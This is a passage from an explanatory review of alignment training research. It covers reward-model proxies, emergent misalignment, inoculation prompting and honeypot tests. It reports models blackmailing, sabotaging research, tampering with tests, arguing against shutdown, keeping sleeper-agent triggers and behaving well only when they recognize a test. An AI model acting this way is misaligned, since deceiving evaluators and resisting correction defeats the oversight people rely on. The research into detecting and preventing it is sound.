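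Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, used full reinforcement learning, but changed the reward model's architecture instead of its data. They split its internal representation in two, computed the score from one part, and trained the other to contain nothing that predicts preferences. Chatbots trained on these scores did better in math and dialogue than those trained with other reward models. But if length helps predict people's choices, the loss doesn't seem to keep it out of the part that determines the score.

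In a harder test, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026, *Alignment Tampering*) trained a chatbot whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI", then had GPT-4.1 rank its answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 ranked the one without "AI" higher 79% of the time, but the reward model fitted to its rankings scored the one with "AI" higher 77% of the time. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%, while best-of-16 sampling raised it from 20% to 60%.

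Hahm and colleagues report that existing defenses, including RRM, could not fully solve this without making the answers worse. RRM's pairs lack on-topic examples of good answers without the word and bad answers with it, which would separate the word from quality. Crome-style edits could supply these examples, provided the editor doesn't also add or remove the word when changing the quality.

Even a reward model with no preference for the word would not be enough. When Hahm and colleagues selected answers with outside reward models without this bias, the word still became more common as $N$ grew, because the chatbot's best answers contained it. Stopping that requires changing which answers the chatbot produces, so that some of the good ones lack the word.

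## Changing the context or reasons around a behavior: what contrasting examples teach

The methods so far alter an input, or an answer that a reward model scores. Researchers can also keep a response unchanged and alter the prompt that leads to it or the reasons that come with it. This can greatly change how a language model behaves in unrelated situations. But the effect often depends on context, so a model can behave well on ordinary prompts and badly on prompts that resemble its training data.

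### The same insecure code, requested and unrequested

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer programming requests with code containing security flaws that users hadn't asked for and weren't warned about. The models then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, for instance by praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen model built for coding.

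*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two control datasets from that work. One kept the users' requests but answered them with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security course. Training on either dataset produced no broad misalignment.

The original dataset and the teaching version form a counterfactual pair at the scale of whole datasets. Their answers are the same, so the difference in general behavior between models trained on them must come from the requests. Betley and colleagues reasoned that slipping insecure code into someone's program implies bad intentions, while writing it for a teacher doesn't.

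In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on the teaching version still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original, so the request did not stop them from learning the behavior. The request did change how far the training generalized beyond code.

Even that result depended on the test prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching version and asked it eight general questions, such as how to make money quickly. Its rate of misaligned answers was close to zero. When they placed the same questions inside a note that described preparing material for a class and stated that the answer contained no intentional errors, the rate rose to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with both kinds of prompt, so the note alone did not cause the misalignment.

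The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%. The original finding still holds for ordinary prompts, but in at least one model the teaching requests confined some of the misalignment to a particular context instead of preventing it.

### Asking for the flaw during training

Inoculation prompting is based on this observation. Researchers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behavior found in the training responses, then leave it out when they use the model.

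Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning on these answers teaches a model both habits, but here every training prompt included an instruction to respond in Spanish. When tested without that instruction, the model answered new questions in capitalized English 75% of the time, although no training answer was in English. When the training prompts asked for capitals instead, the model answered in ordinary Spanish 96% of the time.

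The method can also discourage a proxy. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model to rate restaurant reviews. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance had a high rating and every other review had a low one. The relationship was reversed in the test data. Telling the model during training to give higher ratings to reviews that mention ambiance prevented most of the accuracy loss that the proxy would have caused. Instructions that named the wrong concept were much less effective. The designer had to name the proxy here, whereas counterfactual pairs can remove proxies that nobody has noticed.

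A broad description is sometimes enough. Tan and colleagues used one instruction, which described the assistant as malicious, to greatly reduce emergent misalignment from three datasets. One of the datasets contained only harmless examples of odd tastes in art and music.

### Why an instruction can absorb a behavior

To see how this could work, suppose a language model misbehaves with probability $\sigma(b + cz)$, where $\sigma$ is the same function that turned score differences into probabilities for reward models. The variable $z$ is 1 if the prompt contains the added instruction and 0 otherwise, so $b$ is the general tendency to misbehave and $c$ is the effect of the instruction. Let $b$ start at −4, which gives a rate of 1.8% on ordinary prompts. Fine-tuning on bad responses continues until the rate on the training prompts reaches 90%, which requires $b + cz = 2.2$.

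Without an added instruction, $b$ has to rise to 2.2, and the model misbehaves 90% of the time on all prompts. Now suppose the training prompts contain an instruction that encourages the behavior, with $c = 5$. The sum $b + c$ starts at 1, which gives a misbehavior rate of 73%, and has to rise by only 1.2. Gradient descent changes $b$ and $c$ by equal amounts when $z = 1$, as it did the two weights in the two-pixel example. So $b$ rises by only 0.6, and the misbehavior rate on ordinary prompts ends at about 3%.

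Tan and colleagues give much the same explanation in words. They say the instruction makes the response less surprising, which leaves less pressure on the model to change in general. This implies that an instruction should inoculate better if it elicits the behavior more strongly before training. Wichers and colleagues tested this in four sets of experiments and found correlations between the two of 0.57 to 0.90. The prediction failed for a model without instruction training, where some instructions worked even though none had elicited the behavior beforehand.

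The small model also predicts that an irrelevant instruction, with $c = 0$ at the start, would help somewhat. The sum would have to rise by 6.2, leaving $b$ at −0.9 and the rate on ordinary prompts at 29%. But irrelevant instructions did little against emergent misalignment in Tan and colleagues' tests. Real models apparently do not split the change so evenly between the instruction and everything else.

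Other results are harder to explain. Wichers and colleagues tried to prevent sycophancy by telling a model during training to "behave" as if the user's solution were correct. Replacing "behave" with "respond" made the instruction much less effective. Tan and colleagues studied a model that comes to prefer owls after training on another model's lists of numbers. Instructions to love owls and to hate owls both prevented this, but an instruction to love birds did not. The word "owl" seems to have mattered more than the meaning of the instruction.

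In the small model, inoculation leaves the rate of misbehavior at 90% when the instruction is present. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports the same pattern in reinforcement learning, where two Qwen models could pass a test by tampering with it. They exploited this loophole nearly 100% of the time with an added sentence in the training prompts, and almost never without it. The paper concludes that the behavior depended on the prompt and that the models had not deeply internalized it. This dependence is useful if later prompts contain nothing like the sentence.

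### Changing the prompt on good responses

Recontextualization, which includes the output training used against sycophancy, also pairs responses with new prompts. Azarbal and colleagues introduced one version in October 2025. As Dubiński and colleagues describe it, a model generates responses under a prompt that discourages misbehavior, then trains on them under a prompt that permits it. This trains the model to behave well even when its instructions allow misbehavior.

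The same arithmetic suggests why training on good responses under a permissive prompt could help on ordinary prompts. With $b = -4$ and $c = 5$, the model misbehaves 73% of the time under the permissive prompt. If training lowers that rate to 1%, $b$ falls by 2.8, and the rate on ordinary prompts drops from 1.8% to 0.1%. Training only on ordinary prompts until their rate reaches 1% would lower $b$ by only 0.6, and the model would still misbehave about 60% of the time under the permissive prompt.

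In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used a variant to try to reduce misbehavior by older models from the AI company Anthropic. They experimented with honeypots, which are fictional scenarios that offer a model an unethical way to achieve its goal. The test honeypots involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them.

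The researchers first had Claude generate thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated responses with an added instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and act transparently, and removed the instruction before training. The new responses discussed ethics more often, whereas the earlier ones had tended to ignore the unethical option. Training on the new responses reduced the rate to about 3%.

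Kutasov and colleagues also tried the more adversarial version, which pairs a training prompt containing an instruction to stop at nothing with a well-behaved response. They report that this reduces misalignment more because the instruction would normally increase it.

### Training on advice and reasons

Training on the honeypot data greatly improved the model's score on the test honeypots but did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

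An alternative was to train the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. In the honeypots, the AI faces the dilemma itself and has to act. The advice data therefore differed much more from the honeypots than the earlier data did, but it worked at least as well with far less text.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misbehavior in test honeypots |
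|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar honeypots | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, generated with ethical instructions | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of this kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The model trained on advice also scored best overall on misaligned behavior in an older version of the automated audit. This result matters more because the audit did not resemble either training set.

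The quality of the responses mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues take this as evidence that a model learns more from the reasons for an action than from the action alone. But the rewriting could also have improved the advice itself, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons.

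They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The stories described a character's thoughts as well as its actions, and were not about blackmail or other test scenarios. Together, these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning, but that training also aimed to make the model harmless, so it was an easier test of durability than training on an unrelated task.

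The order of training can matter as well. *Model Spec Midtraining* by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about the principles they should follow, then gave them ordinary alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed. As in the insecure-code result, models generalized differently from the same examples of behavior depending on how those examples were explained.

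### Reasons in simpler experiments

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the value of reasons on a much simpler habit, putting the final answer in a box. They trained a small Qwen model on boxed answers to math questions, then asked it about other things, such as gifts or technical problems. It boxed 10.3% of those answers. When each training response began with the statement that the assistant always boxes its final answer, the share rose to 94.5%.

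When the researchers excluded the boxed answer from the loss and trained only on the rest of each response, the share was 97.4%. The stated rule could therefore produce the habit without direct training on the box, probably because a model that has just written that it boxes its answers tends to do so.

A control complicates this explanation. When De la Fuente and Conmy replaced the rule with a sentence saying that the question came from a larger set of problems, the model still boxed 62.5% of its answers outside math. Other filler sentences gave lower rates, down to 21.5%. The researchers have no explanation. The model may have learned to begin every response with the filler sentence and then box the answer, because a boxed answer had always followed that sentence. If so, part of the benefit of the stated rule may have little to do with its meaning.

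In further experiments, they trained models to express concern for animals or to argue against being shut down. For each behavior, they compared training on responses that gave the relevant reasons with training on versions that made the same recommendation for practical reasons. Training on the original reasons produced stronger behavior on new prompts. This is partly to be expected for animal welfare, because a judge scored how much concern the responses expressed, and the training responses with the original reasons expressed more of it. The shutdown results show that reasons can also spread an undesirable behavior.

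### When contrast teaches a condition

When a dataset contains bad responses with some cue and good responses without it, the good responses show the model that the cue distinguishes the two cases, as a counterfactual pair would. They may also dilute the bad responses, as a developer might expect.

Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, or on the code first and the conversations afterwards. They then asked the model general questions, with and without a request to answer in a code-like format. The first row of the table comes from the original experiments on emergent misalignment.

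| Training data | Misaligned, ordinary prompts | Misaligned, coding cue |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | 20% | 65% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% conversations | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% conversations | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 conversations | Near zero | 0.41% |

A small share of ordinary conversations in the data removed nearly all visible misalignment on ordinary prompts. With the coding cue, misalignment remained common even when four fifths of the data was good, and it extended far beyond bad code.

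The condition can be a topic as well as a format. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of harmful recipes for fish dishes and safe recipes for other food. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but when the same questions were reworded to mention fishing or the sea, up to 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

The small model explains why mixing and later training can have such different effects. Suppose bad responses always come with a cue that initially has no effect, so $c$ starts at 0. As calculated earlier, training only on these responses until the model misbehaves 90% of the time with the cue leaves $b = -0.9$ and $c = 3.1$. Without the cue, the model still misbehaves 29% of the time.

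If the data also contain good responses to prompts without the cue, and training continues until the rate of bad responses on those prompts is 1%, $b$ must fall to −4.6. The bad responses with the cue are still in the data, so $c$ must rise from 3.1 to 6.8 to keep the rate with the cue at 90%. The good examples therefore more than double the weight on the cue. If the model is trained on the good examples afterwards instead, $b$ still falls to −4.6, but nothing keeps $b + c$ high, so $c$ stays at 3.1 and the rate with the cue drops to 18%.

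De la Fuente and Conmy found a similar difference for a behavior they wanted to keep. They trained a Qwen model to respond in line with a philosophy of impermanence, which made it less likely, in fictional tests, to harm people or copy itself elsewhere. Mixing in the model's own answers to ordinary instructions from the start of training preserved this improvement, but adding them only afterwards weakened it.

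The earlier training matters too. In another experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy fine-tuned two released models on ordinary answers. The model given only alignment training lost up to 88% of its improvement, while the one first trained on documents about the philosophy lost up to 39%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the sizes of the losses are uncertain.

### Cues that nobody expected

Later training does not always remove the condition on a behavior. Dubiński and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when a hidden trigger appeared. In some cases the triggered behavior survived further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which used prompts found by searching for misbehavior.

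This can happen in the small model if the trigger's effect is large enough. When $b + c = 10$, lowering $b$ by 4 leaves the rate with the trigger at 99.8%. Adversarial training would correct the problem directly if its search found the trigger. If the search finds only other prompts, the corrections are all examples of good behavior without the trigger, and none shows that the trigger should make no difference.

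The most informative missing example is a prompt that contains the cue, paired with a good response. Consistency training supplies such examples for known cues, and the adversarial form of recontextualization supplies them for prompts that encourage misbehavior. But a developer can't easily add these examples without knowing what condition the model has learned.

Inoculation can make it hard to guess which cues will trigger a behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that leads models to adopt Hitler's identity when a prompt asks for a particular answer format. The inoculating instruction told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without the instruction, most of the inoculated models claimed to be Hitler no more than 1% of the time, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. With the instruction, they did so nearly 100% of the time.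 Some models also did so fairly often when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

The prohibition shares several words with the inoculating instruction but means the opposite. As with the owls, the models seem to have associated the behavior partly with the words. The results varied widely between training runs. With another inoculating instruction, only very similar prompts elicited the behavior, so this much unpredictability isn't inevitable.

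In one experiment, training a model on its own answers reduced how often it later gave misaligned answers. Models were trained to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction that asked for them. After GPT-4.1 trained on another model's wrong answers, repeating the instruction led to misaligned answers to 21.6% of general questions. After it trained on its own wrong answers, the rate was 11.6%, and similar or opposite instructions had no visible effect. Training on a model's own answers was less reliable elsewhere and did not help Qwen3-32B.

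In the other, Dubiński and colleagues included the reasoning that led to each wrong answer. For DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the training instruction was 3.1% with the reasoning and 6.3% for the same answers without it. The reasoning probably gave the model a harmless explanation for the wrong answers, such as the user wanting them, much as the teaching requests did for insecure code.

Dubiński and colleagues use these results to interpret a more realistic experiment at Anthropic. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from reinforcement learning by 75% to 90%. The models trained on their own responses, including their reasoning, which may explain why the method worked well. But the tests did not measure misbehavior when the inoculating instruction was present.

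### Good behavior can be conditional too

Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one honeypot when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Safety training had apparently made some of the model's good behavior depend on the name Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe.

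Most of the safety data for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats, without tools for tasks such as searching files or sending messages. Kutasov and colleagues think this was largely responsible for the blackmail, because in situations that looked unlike the safety data, the models fell back on patterns from pretraining, which includes many stories about dangerous AIs.

One of their remedies was conventional data augmentation. They added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts to the existing chats used for reinforcement learning. The user's request stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for answering it. Scores on the honeypots then improved faster during training, although none of the new examples required the model to act on its own.

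The added tools presumably helped because they made the format less informative. If training covers harmful requests only in plain chats, the model can learn to treat that format as part of the condition for behaving well. Adding irrelevant tools breaks this link, as mirroring did for the direction a dog faces. The improvement was small, so the format was probably only part of the problem.

### When a model recognizes the test

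Honeypot tests often contain cues that they are tests, such as dramatic plots and conveniently placed evidence, and a model that recognizes these cues may behave differently than it would in real use. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the speaker attributes Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0% misalignment rate in Anthropic's tests to the model realizing that it was being tested.

Kutasov and colleagues provide another reason to distrust the score. Sonnet 4.5 was one of the two released models that Anthropic trained on artificial honeypots. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training. The two accounts are compatible because training on honeypots could teach a model to recognize them, though neither source shows that this happened with Sonnet 4.5.

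Good test results are weaker evidence when a model recognizes that it is being tested. If a model behaves well in 300 independent trials, its true rate of misbehavior in such situations is probably below 1%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. But if the model recognizes 95% of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 15 provide information about its behavior when it believes a situation is real, and the limit rises to about 18%. More tests of the same kind would lower this limit only slowly, and researchers rarely know which trials the model recognized.

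A bad test result can also mislead. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude sometimes treated a honeypot as the opening of a dramatic story and continued the story. A model that misbehaves in such a test might therefore behave well in an equivalent real situation. The models in their main experiments finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they could not have memorized it, but they could still have recognized it as artificial.

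This matters for any attempt to determine what training has taught a model. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, describes audits before release as one of the forms of oversight on which the safety of advanced AI increasingly depends. An audit that covers many topics can still miss a condition if all its prompts share a feature that the model associates with tests. Such a gap can be large. In an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, models given further safety training on chats no longer misbehaved in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained in tests where the models acted as agents.

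Augmentation is only a partial remedy. Developers can remove obvious signs of testing, vary the format and add the same signs to ordinary tasks, which makes each sign less useful for recognizing a test. But every example they train on is part of training, so they can't directly show the model that good behavior should continue outside it. A model that behaves well only when it believes developers are training or testing it would fit all of these examples.
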